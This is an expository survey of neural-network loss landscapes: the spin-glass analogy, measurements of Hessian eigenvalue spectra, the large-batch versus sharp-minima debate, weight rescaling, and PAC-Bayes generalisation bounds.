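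Just above the lowest energy, all critical points in the band are minima. Higher up there are also saddles of index 1, then saddles of index 2, and so on up to the threshold. *Landscape k-complexity of isotropic centered Gaussian fields* (2025) finds the same layers in Gaussian fields on flat space for some parameter values, so this layering does not depend on the sphere.

For H = 3, the formulas give about e^(0.0132Λ) minima and e^(0.347Λ) critical points in all. With Λ = 1,000, that is roughly half a million minima among 10¹⁵⁰ critical points. Choromanska and colleagues argued that SGD easily leaves the high saddles, because they have many directions of descent, and gets stuck near the threshold. To go lower, it would have to climb barriers that grow with Λ, which takes exponentially long, and it would gain at most 1.5 per cent.

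Sagun and colleagues simulated the three-spin glass and ran gradient descent from 5,000 random starting points at each system size. In small systems, descent stopped at widely scattered energies, many of them high, but in large systems it stopped in a narrow band just above the predicted threshold. SGD reached the same level as gradient descent, so noise was not needed to avoid bad minima.

### The experiment on shrunken digits

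Choromanska and colleagues then looked for the same narrowing in networks. They trained 1,000 networks with one hidden layer at each of five widths, on MNIST images shrunk to 10 × 10 pixels. Each network started from different random weights and was trained for 200 passes through the data. The narrow networks sometimes ended with a high test loss. As the width increased, the test losses became lower and closer together, and their spread shrank even after rescaling to allow for the lower average.

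They also measured how well a network's training loss predicted its test loss among the networks of each width:

| Hidden units | 25 | 50 | 100 | 250 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation between training and test loss | 0.76 | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.41 |

From this, they concluded that searching for the lowest possible training loss is of little use in large networks and may lead to overfitting. The fall in correlation is weaker evidence than it looks. When all runs reach almost the same training loss, the small remaining differences can't predict much about test loss, even if a much higher training loss would still mean a higher test loss.

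To check that training had not stopped at high saddles, Choromanska et al. (2015) computed the Hessian for networks with up to 100 hidden units. The solutions were minima or saddles with about 1 per cent negative eigenvalues. This agrees only roughly with the theory, in which the number of downhill directions at a low-index saddle does not grow with the size of the network. In a network with a few thousand weights, 1 per cent is a few dozen downhill directions.

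The experiment also tested the theory on networks with one hidden layer, where it predicts very little. Such a network has H = 2, so its energy is a quadratic function on a sphere. As Sagun and colleagues note, this function has only 2Λ critical points, one pair for each eigenvector of a random matrix. Only the lowest-energy pair are minima, and both have the same energy, so the band has no width. The layered band requires H of at least 3, which means at least two hidden layers. The narrowing of the losses is a real result about wide networks, but it does not confirm the spin-glass calculation.

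### What the assumptions remove

Choromanska, LeCun and Ben Arous (2015), in *Open Problem*, called their assumptions "possibly unrealistic" and asked whether some could be dropped while keeping the connection between deep networks and spin glasses. Sagun and colleagues wrote that they were not suggesting the two were directly equivalent, and proposed that both might be examples of a more general phenomenon.

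The model's most serious omission is the data. Kawaguchi points out that the correct answers drop out of the final formula, so the loss is the same whatever the network is supposed to learn. Digits with their true labels and digits with random labels would give the same landscape. The nonlinearity drops out too. Because the model assumes that all inputs are independent, it also has no correlations between pixels or between examples. Yet LeCun, Kanter and Solla had found in 1991 that the inputs alone can determine the Hessian of a linear neuron. We can learn something about trainability in general from such a model, but nothing about generalisation.

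The threshold also implies that training will stop above the global minimum, however large the network, but real networks with enough weights can fit all their training examples. In Sagun and colleagues' own comparison of gradient descent and SGD, a network with hidden layers of 500 and 300 units reached a training loss of about 0.00014 on full-sized MNIST, and the loss was still falling slowly. A network that fits its training data perfectly is at a global minimum, which usually belongs to a connected surface of solutions, whereas the minima of the spin glass are isolated points.

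Sagun and colleagues did report a floor in one experiment. They trained "student" networks of different sizes on the output probabilities of a "teacher" network, and every student stopped at a training loss of 0.017 to 0.018. Because the larger students could have copied the teacher exactly, Sagun and colleagues expected a minimum of zero and conjectured that the students had reached a spin-glass floor. But if the loss was ordinary cross-entropy, its lowest possible value is the entropy of the teacher's probabilities, which is above zero whenever the teacher is unsure. The students may therefore have been close to the global minimum.

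### Repairs to the theory

Kawaguchi began with linear networks of any depth, which have no nonlinear units. For squared loss, under mild conditions on the data, he proved that every local minimum is a global minimum and every other critical point is a saddle. Baldi and Hornik had proved this for one hidden layer in 1989 and conjectured it for deeper networks. With one hidden layer, the Hessian at every saddle has at least one negative eigenvalue. Deeper networks also have saddles where it has none, so the Hessian doesn't show which direction lowers the loss.

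The products of weights used earlier show how depth can slow the escape from a saddle. Take the loss ½(uv − 1)² and start both weights at 0.01, near the saddle at the origin. Under gradient flow, each weight grows at a rate proportional to its size and reaches 0.5 after about 4 units of time. For the loss ½(uvw − 1)², whose Hessian at the origin is zero, each weight grows at a rate proportional to its square and takes about 98 units. Neither loss has a poor local minimum, but the deeper model trains much more slowly from small weights.

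Kawaguchi extended these results to rectified networks while keeping only two of the seven assumptions he counted in the spin-glass derivation. He still assumed that every path is active with the same probability and that its activity is independent of the inputs and weights. The loss now depends on the correct answers again, which is an improvement. However, averaging over the activity makes the network linear, and the theorem is about the error of this averaged network.

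A network with one rectified unit shows why that assumption matters. Let the output be v·max(0, ux), with one example, x = 1, whose correct answer is 1. At u = −1 the unit is off, so the output is 0 and the loss is ½. Small changes to u or v leave the unit off and the loss unchanged, so the gradient is zero and the point is a flat local minimum. It is a poor one, since u = v = 1 gives zero loss. The theorem does not exclude it because, contrary to the assumption, the weights in a real network determine which units are active.

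Baskerville, Keating and colleagues (2021), in *The Loss Surfaces of Neural Networks with General Activation Functions*, kept the spin-glass assumptions but removed the restriction to rectified units. They approximated any reasonable activation function with straight pieces and found that it adds a non-random term to the spin-glass energy. This term leaves the thresholds and exponential growth rates unchanged and affects only the finer estimates of the number of critical points. They considered it a strength of the theory that the original result does not depend on one particular activation function, but a weakness that the theory is insensitive to a choice that matters a great deal in practice.

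They also tested the assumption that path activity is independent. If it held, each unit would be active on about the same fraction of inputs, and with 10,000 inputs the fractions would differ by only about half a percentage point. In most of their tests, on both trained and untrained networks, the fractions varied widely from unit to unit. The fraction of units active on a given input varied much less from input to input.

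### What survives of the analogy

Most later theorists stopped trying to derive a network's loss from a spin glass. According to Baskerville and colleagues, they instead used functions like the spin-glass energy as a simplified setting for studying gradient descent, often adding a hidden signal to be learned. Baskerville (2023) reports in *Random matrix theory and the loss surfaces of neural networks* that the spacings between neighbouring eigenvalues of real Hessians follow random-matrix statistics, even though the overall distribution of eigenvalues is not a semicircle. From 2018, researchers directly tested the separate question of whether training slows down over time as a glass does.

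The qualitative findings have held up better than the mapping from networks to spin glasses. High-loss critical points in small networks tend to be saddles, wide networks trained from different starting points reach similar losses, and poor minima exist but rarely stop a wide network from training. The exact threshold and the isolated minima are results about the spin-glass model rather than about real networks.

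The spin-glass model is least helpful on flatness. When the lower edge of a semicircle of eigenvalues touches zero, as it does in Bray and Dean's random field at the energy where minima become the most common critical points, only about 0.2 per cent of the eigenvalues lie within 1 per cent of the semicircle's width from zero. In a network that fits its examples exactly and has many more weights than examples, most of the Hessian's eigenvalues are exactly zero. Later measurements of large networks also found outliers far above the bulk, which a semicircle does not have.

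## 2016–2020: measuring the Hessian spectrum

The random-field model predicted that the Hessian's eigenvalues would be distributed in a semicircle, but Dauphin and colleagues had already seen a large peak at zero in small networks. From 2016, researchers computed whole spectra, first for networks with as few as 18 weights and by 2018 for image classifiers with tens of millions. They found that most eigenvalues were near zero, with roughly as many outliers as the data had classes.

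### Eigenvalues without the matrix

A network with 28 million weights has a Hessian H with about 8 × 10¹⁴ entries, which would fill three petabytes. But multiplying H by a vector z takes only two passes of differentiation. The first gives the gradient g. The second differentiates the inner product g·z, a single number, with respect to the weights, which gives Hz.

For the loss ½(uv − 1)², the gradient is ((uv − 1)v, (uv − 1)u). Its inner product with z = (1, 0) is uv² − v, whose derivatives with respect to u and v are v² and 2uv − 1. At u = v = 1 both derivatives equal 1, which gives (1, 1), the first column of the Hessian at that point.

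Multiplying a random vector by H over and over eventually turns it towards the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue in absolute size. The Lanczos method, which dates from 1950, gets much more out of the same products:

1. Choose a random vector z₁ of length 1.
2. Compute Hz₁. Record α₁, its component along z₁, and subtract that component.
3. Record the length β₁ of what remains, and divide by it to get the next unit vector, z₂.
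4. Do the same with z₂, subtracting the components along both z₂ and z₁, and continue for m steps.
5. Build an m-by-m matrix T with the α's on its diagonal and the β's on either side, and find its eigenvalues. This takes almost no time if m is about 100.

The outermost eigenvalues of T soon match the outliers of H. Estimating the bulk requires a further step, stochastic quadrature. On average, a random unit vector z has an equal share of its squared length along every eigenvector of H. So for any function f, the average of zᵀf(H)z over random z equals the average of f over all P eigenvalues. For a single z, Lanczos started from z approximates zᵀf(H)z by a sum of f over the m eigenvalues of T, each term weighted by the squared first component of the corresponding eigenvector. The sum is exact if f is a polynomial of degree up to 2m − 1. To draw the spectrum, one takes f to be a narrow bell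 curve, slides its centre along the eigenvalue axis and averages the sums over a few random z.

Ghorbani, Krishnan and Xiao (2019), in *An Investigation into Neural Net Optimization via Hessian Eigenvalue Density*, estimated the spectrum using 90 steps and bell curves about 0.003 wide. They checked the method on a network with 15,910 weights, small enough to compute every eigenvalue exactly. The area between the true and estimated curves was 0.0012, against a total area of 1. With ten graphics processors, 90 steps took about an hour for a network trained on CIFAR-10. For ResNet-18, an 11-million-weight network trained on the ImageNet photographs, the 90 steps took about 20 hours, half as long as training the network.

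In exact arithmetic, each new Lanczos vector is perpendicular to all the earlier ones, but rounding errors spoil this. Ghorbani and colleagues corrected for it at every step, which meant storing all 90 vectors, about 10 gigabytes for 28 million weights in single precision. Papyan (2018), in *The Full Spectrum of Deepnet Hessians at Scale*, skipped the correction, kept three vectors and used one graphics processor. Skipping the correction produces "ghosts", false extra copies of eigenvalues.

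Both versions lose some detail. With bell curves 0.003 wide, a direction with curvature 0.001 cannot be distinguished from a flat one. One outlier among 10 million eigenvalues accounts for a ten-millionth of the area, so it shows up only on a logarithmic scale. Two outliers close together merge. Papyan therefore found the largest eigenvalues separately, by repeatedly multiplying a set of vectors by H and keeping them perpendicular, and removed them before running Lanczos. This shows the remaining eigenvalues more sharply, because the width of Papyan's bell curves is about 0.27 per cent of the range of the spectrum. If the bulk runs from −0.2 to 0.4 and the outliers reach 10, removing them cuts the width from 0.027 to 0.0016.

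### A bulk and a few outliers

In *Eigenvalues of the Hessian in Deep Learning*, Sagun, Bottou and LeCun (2016) computed the exact Hessian eigenvalues of small networks. In one task, they trained networks with 18 to 434 weights to separate two clouds of points in the plane. All of the networks ended training with two isolated eigenvalues, and extra weights only added eigenvalues near zero. The results were similar with squared loss and cross-entropy. Widening the clouds until they overlapped increased the two large eigenvalues by far more than they varied across 5,000 random starting points. Sagun, Bottou and LeCun concluded that the bulk of eigenvalues near zero depends on the size of the network, while the outliers depend on the data.

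In 2017, Sagun and colleagues varied the number of classes. Their data were random clusters in 100 dimensions, one cluster per class, and their networks had 4,000 to 5,500 weights. They counted the outliers in three ways. These are the counts for networks with rectified units and full-batch gradient descent:

| Classes | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eigenvalues above a cutoff at the bend in the curve | 2 | 5 | 10 | 21 | 49 |
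| Eigenvalues above the largest gap | 3 | 6 | 11 | 4 | 50 |
| Eigenvalues above the largest ratio between neighbours | 4 | 7 | 12 | 21 | 51 |

The number of outlying Hessian eigenvalues is close to the number of classes, but the count depends on how one defines an outlier. In tanh networks, the largest gap in the spectrum separated only two or three eigenvalues from the rest, even with 20 classes.

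On MNIST, widening a network from 10 to 70 hidden units left the large eigenvalues of its Hessian unchanged. Some negative eigenvalues remained long after the loss had almost stopped falling, but they were orders of magnitude smaller than the large ones. Only the residual part S of the Hessian can produce negative curvature, so Sagun and colleagues took the small size of these eigenvalues as support for ignoring S near the end of training.

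### Image networks at full size

Papyan's measurements of VGG11, an image network with 28 million weights, confirmed the outliers but not the argument about S. The Hessian had about ten outliers on each of several data sets with ten classes. Papyan then computed the spectra of G and S separately. In a network trained on handwritten digits, G had outliers at almost the same positions as the full Hessian, and S had none. Most of the bulk came from S.

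The spectrum of S was nearly symmetric about zero. On test data, its density fell off roughly as |λ|^(−2.7), whereas a semicircle density is zero beyond its edge. Similar power-law tails appear in later measurements of language models. During training on CIFAR-10, G grew until the training error stopped falling quickly, then shrank until it was negligible next to S. Under cross-entropy, a good fit shrinks both S and G, so S need not vanish before G.

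With 50,000 images and ten outputs, G has curvature in at most 500,000 directions, so at least 27.5 million directions get all their curvature from S. The loss is nearly flat along these directions, but it can curve slightly down or up.

Ghorbani and colleagues tracked the spectrum through training. Large negative eigenvalues dominated at the start but disappeared within 400 steps, less than 1 per cent of the run. After that, more than 99.99 per cent of eigenvalues were close to zero. On ImageNet, however, the negative eigenvalues remained significant. At the end of training, their absolute values added up to 0.434, against 0.449 for the positive ones, on a scale normalised by the number of weights. Ghorbani and colleagues suspected that earlier work had found only tiny negative eigenvalues because it used small data sets, which a network can fit perfectly. Their network could not fit ImageNet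 perfectly, so its remaining errors still contributed to S.

### Ten classes, ten outliers

In *Measurements of Three-Level Hierarchical Structure in the Outliers in the Spectrum*, Papyan (2019) traced the link between the number of outliers and the number of classes to the averages of certain gradients. Each example has one such gradient for every class, computed as if that class were its label. With ten classes and 5,000 examples in each, this gives 500,000 vectors. G is the average of their outer products, each weighted by the probability that the network assigns to the assumed label.

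G averages the outer products of vectors without first subtracting their mean, so it is not a covariance. If the vectors cluster around a mean m, G equals mmᵀ plus their scatter around m. The first term contributes an eigenvalue of |m|² in a single direction, while the scatter is spread over many directions. LeCun, Kanter and Solla's linear neuron had one large eigenvalue for the same reason, because its inputs all had a mean of ½.

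The 500,000 vectors fall into 100 groups by true class and assumed label. In the ten groups where the two agree, the average is close to zero at the end of training, because training has driven those gradients down. The other 90 group averages form ten clusters of nine, one for each true class, and the ten cluster centres produce the ten outliers. Within each cluster, the weighted deviations from the centre sum to zero, so they span eight independent directions. Across the ten clusters, these directions give 80 smaller eigenvalues, which Papyan called a mini-bulk. The scatter of individual vectors around their group averages produces the main bulk of G.

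Papyan tested this account on three data sets, three kinds of network and 20 sample sizes, training with 100 learning rates in each case and keeping the best. The eigenvalues of the 10-by-10 matrix of inner products between cluster centres matched the outliers with small deviations. In *Traces of Class/Cross-Class Structure Pervade Deep Learning Spectra* (2020), Papyan removed one component of G at a time. Without the cluster centres the outliers disappeared, without the deviations between groups the mini-bulk disappeared, and without the scatter the main bulk disappeared.

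The same paper reports a similar pattern in other matrices, including those built from the network's internal features. One eigenvalue lies farthest out because the class averages share a common part. With ten classes, there are nine more outliers, then up to 90 smaller ones.

In deeper layers, the class averages of the features also separate from the scatter and become orthogonal. In 2020, Papyan, Han and Donoho described the extreme case, neural collapse, in which all examples of a class have nearly the same last-layer features late in training and the class centres are equally far apart. If this happened in every layer, 50,000 examples from ten classes would act like ten examples, and G would have at most 10 × 9 = 90 non-zero eigenvalues.

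Papyan proved that in a classifier without hidden layers, a larger ratio of outliers to bulk predicts a lower error rate. Large outliers can therefore be a by-product of well-separated classes, so a sharp solution doesn't necessarily generalise badly.

Separately trained networks share part of this structure. *Dissecting Hessian* (Wu et al., 2020) compared the Hessians of single layers and found that the leading eigenvectors of different models span surprisingly similar subspaces. The paper explained this by approximating a layer's Hessian as a product of two matrices, one for the layer's inputs and one for the errors passed back from later layers.

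### How large the outliers are

In *How the Hessian-Spectrum of Neural Networks Depends on Data*, Singh, Monzio Compagnoni and Orvieto (2026) calculated the size of the outliers, as well as their number, for linear networks of any width and depth with squared loss. They assumed that the inputs are whitened, meaning that they vary by the same amount in every direction, and that consecutive layers are balanced, so that every layer stretches its input by the same factors.

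Let σ be the largest of these factors and L the number of layers. If the network reproduces its labels exactly, then sσ^(2L) must equal α, the share of examples that belong to the largest class. This follows because each class has its own column in the table of labels, with a 1 for every example of the class, so the squared length of the column is the number of examples. The sharpness is Lsσ^(2(L−1)), and substituting for σ gives

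sharpness = L · s^(1/L) · α^(1−1/L)

The two-weight network uv with one example has L = 2 and s = α = 1, so its sharpness is 2, which agrees with the Hessian computed earlier. With s = 1, four layers and ten equal classes, the sharpness is 0.71. If one class makes up half of the data, the sharpness rises to 2.38, and the largest stable learning rate falls by a factor of more than three.

Singh and colleagues dropped the assumptions one by one in experiments on 5,000 images. Sharpness still rose with the share of the largest class when the layers started unbalanced, and the trend was similar with tanh units. The relation broke down with raw instead of whitened images, so the formula can't be relied on for ordinary image networks. The formula also implies that sharpness doesn't depend on the number of examples, but Cohen and colleagues found that it increases with the size of the data set.

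Squared loss also puts a lower bound on sharpness. Suppose the loss is the squared error averaged over K outputs, and each output has a bias, a weight that is added to it. Changing a bias shifts its output equally for every example, so the loss has a curvature of exactly 2/K in that direction, whatever the other weights are. *Flatland* (2026) shows that training with certain large step sizes can reach this bound, which is 0.2 for ten classes. The K largest Hessian eigenvalues are then equal, and some eigenvalues are still negative.

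### Outliers and the speed of training

Outlier eigenvalues could slow the training of a real network, as the steep direction does for the quadratic with curvatures 100 and 1, but only if the flat directions matter for the loss. Ghorbani and colleagues found that they do, since eigenvalues in a small interval around zero made up almost half of the total absolute curvature of a ResNet-32 trained on CIFAR-10.

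This network had no batch normalisation, which rescales the inputs to each unit by their mean and standard deviation over the current mini-batch. Ghorbani and colleagues added batch normalisation to networks that lacked it and removed it from networks that had it, and found that the outliers were consistently much larger without it. They compared the largest eigenvalue with the tenth largest because rescaling the weights of a network with batch normalisation can change every eigenvalue without changing the network's predictions.

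Mini-batch noise also has its largest effect along the eigenvectors of outlier eigenvalues. In a quadratic model of SGD, the average squared step along an eigenvector grows with the square of its eigenvalue. If the noise is equally strong in both directions, steps along a direction of curvature 100 have over 10,000 times the squared length of steps along one of curvature 1. The weights then mostly move back and forth along the steep directions. In ResNet-32 without batch normalisation, the gradient was almost perpendicular to the line from the current weights to the final ones.

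To test the explanation, Ghorbani and colleagues replaced the mini-batch statistics in batch normalisation with statistics from the whole data set, a change already known to slow training. The outliers came back and training was much slower. The largest eigenvalue was about the same in both networks, so sharpness alone could not explain the difference in speed. The experiment is only suggestive, because the altered network also needed a learning rate 100 times lower and the change may have affected more than the outliers. Papyan's VGG11 networks used batch normalisation and still had about ten outliers, so it does not always remove them.

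Ghorbani and colleagues also questioned the view that residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, smooth the loss landscape. Li and colleagues had based this view on two-dimensional pictures of the loss. In ResNet-32, removing the connections moved all the Hessian's eigenvalues closer to zero, so the landscape looked smoother without them. But the Hessian describes the loss only near one point, while the pictures cover a wide slice. The comparison also used the absolute size of the eigenvalues, which depends on the scale of the weights. Ghorbani and colleagues compared the networks only at step 40,000, before the remaining cuts in the learning rate.

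### Does learning happen in the sharp directions?

Gur-Ari, Roberts and Dyer (2018), in *Gradient Descent Happens in a Tiny Subspace*, measured the fraction of the gradient's squared length that lies in the subspace spanned by the top k Hessian eigenvectors, where k is the number of classes. This fraction started small and rose close to 1 early in training in a fully connected network, a convolutional network and ResNet-18. After about 100 steps the subspace changed little, although single eigenvectors sometimes rotated within it. The subspace spanned by the next ten eigenvectors changed quickly. With ten classes, the stability dropped off beyond nine dimensions, so the natural choice of k may be one less than the number of classes.

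For a wider range of cases, they used a measure that needs less computation, the cosine between the gradient g and Hg, where H is the Hessian. It averaged 0.86 to 0.99, including 0.86 for networks trained on random labels. For comparison, they estimated about 0.87 for a random vector in the top subspace and found almost zero for a random vector in the whole space.

They also solved a model with no hidden layer and two classes, each concentrated at a single point. Its Hessian has two non-zero eigenvalues, and the gradient always lies in the subspace spanned by their eigenvectors. Late in training, both eigenvalues are about 1/(ηt) after t steps with learning rate η, so the sharpness falls steadily while the sharp directions stay the same.

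These results led them to suggest that learning may take place mostly in the top subspace. To first order, a step reduces the loss by the learning rate η times the squared length of the gradient, so a step along the top part alone should do nearly as well as a full step. The quadratic ½(100a² + b²) shows how this can fail. At a = 0.1 and b = 1, the gradient is (10, 1), with 99 per cent of its squared length along a. With η = 0.02, the step along a should lower the loss by 2 to first order, but the whole loss is only 1. In fact, a alternates between 0.1 and −0.1 forever, and all the progress comes from b.

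Real networks behave in much the same way. *Accelerating Neural Network Training Along Sharp and Flat Directions* (2025) describes tests in which Song and colleagues trained networks with SGD and then restricted the updates to one subspace. The loss stopped falling when they updated only in the top subspace, but training continued as with ordinary SGD when they updated only in the bulk. In the 2025 paper's own experiments, networks trained on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images with bulk updates from the start often matched or exceeded SGD's test accuracy, but training frequently diverged at larger learning rates.

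*BSFA* (2025) rescaled the top and bulk parts of the update separately after 4,000 steps. Rescaling the top part barely affected training speed, while rescaling the bulk part affected it markedly. *Worker Disagreement Reveals Sharp Directions in Local SGD* (2026) found the same split when several machines train copies of a network and periodically average their weights.

Two later papers offer explanations for why the gradient points in a direction that yields no progress. *Suspicious Alignment of SGD* (2026) attributes this to the step size, since one that suits the bulk can be too large for stable progress in the top subspace. According to *DOME* (2025), the explanation depends on the batch size. With batches close to the full data set, training resembles ordinary gradient descent, which can bounce between the walls of a valley as in the quadratic. With small batches, the top subspace mainly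 carries noise, and removing that subspace from the gradients has little effect on training speed or final accuracy.

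## 2016–2020: small batches, sharp minima and the rescaling objection

Large mini-batches let many processors share the work of a single training step, but practitioners had noticed that networks trained this way often do worse on new data. In *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning*, Keskar, Nocedal and colleagues (2016) argued that this happens because large batches lead training into sharp minima, which generalise worse than the flat minima that small batches lead to.

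### The large-batch gap

Keskar and colleagues trained six networks on images and speech, using batches of either 256 examples or a tenth of the training set (5,000 images for CIFAR-10). They used Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each weight, and trained each network five times at each batch size, from different random starting points, until the loss stopped improving.

Computing Hessian eigenvalues cost too much, so they measured how far the loss can rise near a solution. Each weight wᵢ may move by up to ε(|wᵢ| + 1), with ε = 0.001 in the main test, and ten steps of a standard optimiser search this box for the highest loss. Their measure is

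100 × (highest loss in the box − loss at the solution) / (1 + loss at the solution)

| Network and data | Test accuracy, small / large batch (%) | Sharpness measure, small / large batch |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | 98.0 / 97.8 | 1.2 / 205 |
| Fully connected, TIMIT speech | 64.0 / 59.5 | 1.4 / 311 |
| Shallow convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 80.0 / 77.3 | 28.6 / 707 |
| Deep convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 89.2 / 87.3 | 8.7 / 925 |
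| Shallow convolutional, CIFAR-100 | 49.6 / 46.5 | 29.9 / 259 |
| Deep convolutional, CIFAR-100 | 63.1 / 57.8 | 12.8 / 422 |

On MNIST, the large-batch network's sharpness of 205 means that moving each weight by about a thousandth can raise the loss by about 2. For comparison, a network that gives all ten digits equal probability has a loss of ln 10, or 2.3. The same search for the worst change raises the small-batch network's loss by about 0.01. Average training accuracy was above 98 per cent in every case, so the gap in test accuracy did not come from a failure to fit the data.

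The large-batch solution is sharper than the small-batch one in every network, but its sharpness does not predict how much accuracy the network loses. The deep CIFAR-10 network has the sharpest large-batch solution and loses 2 points, while the deep CIFAR-100 network has less than half that sharpness and loses more than 5.

Keskar and colleagues repeated the search in random 100-dimensional subspaces, and the large-batch solutions were still 12 to 84 times sharper than the small-batch ones. The loss rose steeply only in a subspace with about 5 per cent of the dimensions. They also trained with small batches for 100 passes through the data, saved the weights after each pass, and continued from each saved point with large batches. Starting from an early point gave sharp solutions and no gain in accuracy, while starting from a late one gave flatter and more accurate solutions. They argued that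 small-batch noise pushes the weights out of sharp valleys.

One of their attempted remedies produced evidence against this account. When they added randomly flipped, rotated and shifted images to the training data, the deep CIFAR-10 network reached 90.3 per cent test accuracy with large batches and 89.8 per cent with small ones, a difference within the variation between runs. The large-batch solution generalised no worse even though it was some fifty times sharper, with a sharpness of 469 against roughly 9 for small batches.

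### Longer training and larger steps

A batch of 4,096 gives 12 updates per pass through CIFAR-10, against about 390 for a batch of 128. Hoffer, Hubara and Soudry (2017) argued in *Train longer, generalize better* that large batches generalise worse because they give fewer updates. Their ResNet-44 reached 92.8 per cent validation accuracy with batches of 128 and 86.1 per cent with batches of 4,096. Raising the learning rate by a factor of √32 brought the large-batch result to 89.3 per cent. Also computing the batch-normalisation statistics on groups of 128 images brought it to 90.5, and training for 32 times as many passes, which equalises the number of updates, brought it to 93.1. Across six networks, large batches with all three changes beat small batches on five and fell 0.13 points short on the sixth.

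Keskar and colleagues had also trained without a time limit, but they stopped when the loss no longer improved. Hoffer and colleagues found that continuing to train at a high learning rate improved final accuracy even while validation error stayed level. This may explain why the two groups got different results.

Training for longer loses the time that large batches were meant to save. In *Accurate, Large Minibatch SGD*, Goyal, Dollár and colleagues (2017) kept the number of passes over the data fixed and multiplied the learning rate by the same factor as the batch size. If the gradient barely changes over k small steps, one step on the k batches combined, with k times the learning rate, has nearly the same effect. The gradient changes quickly at the start of training, so they raised the learning rate gradually over the first five passes.

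With this recipe, a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet had an error of 23.60 per cent with batches of 256 and 23.74 per cent with batches of 8,192. At the larger size, the error was 41.67 per cent with an unchanged learning rate and 26.22 per cent with the square-root rule. The error rose with batches larger than 8,192. When Goyal and colleagues omitted the gradual start, training error rose along with validation error, so they concluded that the difficulty was in optimisation rather than generalisation.

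The large-batch run took about 14,000 updates and the small-batch run about 450,000, so a shortage of updates cannot be the whole cause of the gap. Hoffer and colleagues found, however, that the linear rule worked less well on CIFAR-10. Both papers show that a large batch need not hurt generalisation, but they leave open whether flatness helps, because larger steps and longer training may also change the sharpness of the solution. Hoffer and colleagues assumed that flat minima matter, and argued that the weights need many updates to travel far enough to find a flat one.

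### One function, many curvatures

Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) showed in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* that rescaling a network's weights can change sharpness without changing its predictions. For example, a network with one rectified unit and weights w and a has output a·max(0, wx). Multiplying w by 10 and dividing a by 10 leaves the output the same for every input x.

With the same single example as before, x = 1 with correct answer 1, the loss for positive w is

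L = ½(aw − 1)²

This is the two-weight loss whose Hessian appeared earlier. Wherever the network fits the example, the residual part is zero, and the Gauss–Newton part has w² and a² on its diagonal and only one non-zero eigenvalue. That eigenvalue must equal the sum of the diagonal entries:

sharpness = a² + w²

At a = w = 1 the sharpness is 2. At w = 10 and a = 0.1 it is 100.01, and at w = 1,000 and a = 0.001 it is just over a million. All three networks have the same error on any test set, but the largest stable learning rate falls from 1 at the first point to about 0.02 at the second, so the rescaling affects trainability without changing generalisation.

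The same trick works in any network with rectified units, because one can multiply a layer's weights by a positive number and divide the next layer's by it. Dinh and colleagues proved that any minimum whose Hessian is not zero has an equivalent minimum that is arbitrarily sharp. In deeper networks, rescaling several layers can make many eigenvalues large at once.

Other definitions of flatness fail as well. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber described a flat minimum as a large connected region of nearly constant error. In the example, the region where aw lies between 0.9 and 1.1 is a strip whose width at a given a is 0.2/a. Each doubling of a adds about 0.14 to its area, so the total area is infinite. Dinh and colleagues proved that every minimum of a one-hidden-layer rectified network, apart from those with a zero weight matrix, has a region of infinite volume, so by this definition they are all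 equally flat.

Measuring sharpness by the highest loss within a fixed distance of a minimum does not help either. The loss rises to about 0.011 within a distance of 0.1 from a = w = 1, but to at least 0.5 within the same distance from a = 10 and w = 0.1, because that neighbourhood includes w = 0, where the network outputs zero. Dinh and colleagues extended this argument to the full-space measure of Keskar and colleagues, but could not find a similar problem with the random-subspace version under layer rescaling.

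The objection refutes the claim that low raw curvature alone causes good generalisation. In the example, the same function can have any largest Hessian eigenvalue from 2 upwards, so that eigenvalue alone cannot predict test error. The objection does not refute the correlation that Keskar and colleagues observed, because ordinary training reaches only some of the rescaled versions. Under gradient flow, w² and a² change at the same rate, so w² − a² stays constant. If both weights start between −1 and 1, this difference stays between −1 and 1, and any exact fit that the flow reaches has a sharpness between 2 and √5 (about 2.24). The flow therefore cannot reach the point with sharpness 100.01. SGD takes finite steps, so it conserves the difference only approximately, but sharpness can still be compared between networks with similar starting points and training.

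*Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) gives a later counterexample that does not use rescaling. It compares solutions reached with different amounts of data, and its experiments suggest that solutions from a large data set look sharp on the loss of a smaller one. In high-dimensional problems, none of the flat minima it found performed as well as these solutions.

### Flatness measured against a prior

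Dinh and colleagues suspected that the trouble came from dropping the prior. In the description-length argument, a change of units stretches a weight's prior range and its tolerated interval equally, so it has no effect on the bit count. PAC-Bayes bounds keep this comparison with a prior. (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct".)

Let P be a probability distribution over weights, fixed before seeing the training data, and let Q be another, chosen afterwards. A network with random weights drawn from Q has some average training error and some average error on new data. For N training examples, with probability at least 1 − δ, every Q satisfies

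error on new data ≤ training error + √[(KL(Q‖P) + ln(N/δ)) / (2(N − 1))]

The Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(Q‖P) is the average under Q of ln(Q/P), and it measures how much more specific Q is than P. Suppose both are bell curves along each weight, with variance s for Q and λ for P, and with centres a distance d apart. Each weight then contributes

½[s/λ − 1 + d²/λ + ln(λ/s)]

If the loss is flat along a weight, Q can be as wide as P there without raising the training error, and with d = 0 the weight adds nothing to the KL divergence. If the valley is so narrow that Q must be ten times narrower than P, the weight adds about 1.8 even with d = 0. A wide valley close to the centre of the prior therefore gives a strong guarantee.

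At w = 10 and a = 0.1, the weights lie farther from a prior centred near zero, and a must be specified more precisely because w multiplies any change in it by 10. The bound is therefore looser than at a = w = 1, but it still holds as an upper limit on the error.

Dziugaite and Roy (2017), in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, computed such bounds for networks with 326,000 to 2.4 million weights. They trained each network with SGD on 55,000 MNIST images to tell the digits 0–4 from 5–9. They centred P on the network's random starting weights, then adjusted the centre and width of Q by gradient descent to make the bound as small as possible.

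The bounds on test error, computed with a tighter form of the theorem, were between 16.1 and 22.3 per cent, while the randomised networks had test errors of 3.2 to 3.5 per cent. For a network with 471,000 weights, the divergence was only 5,144, or about 0.09 per training example. When the labels were random, it was 201,131 and the bound was 135 per cent, which guarantees nothing. Bounds that depend only on the size of the network would be the same in both cases.

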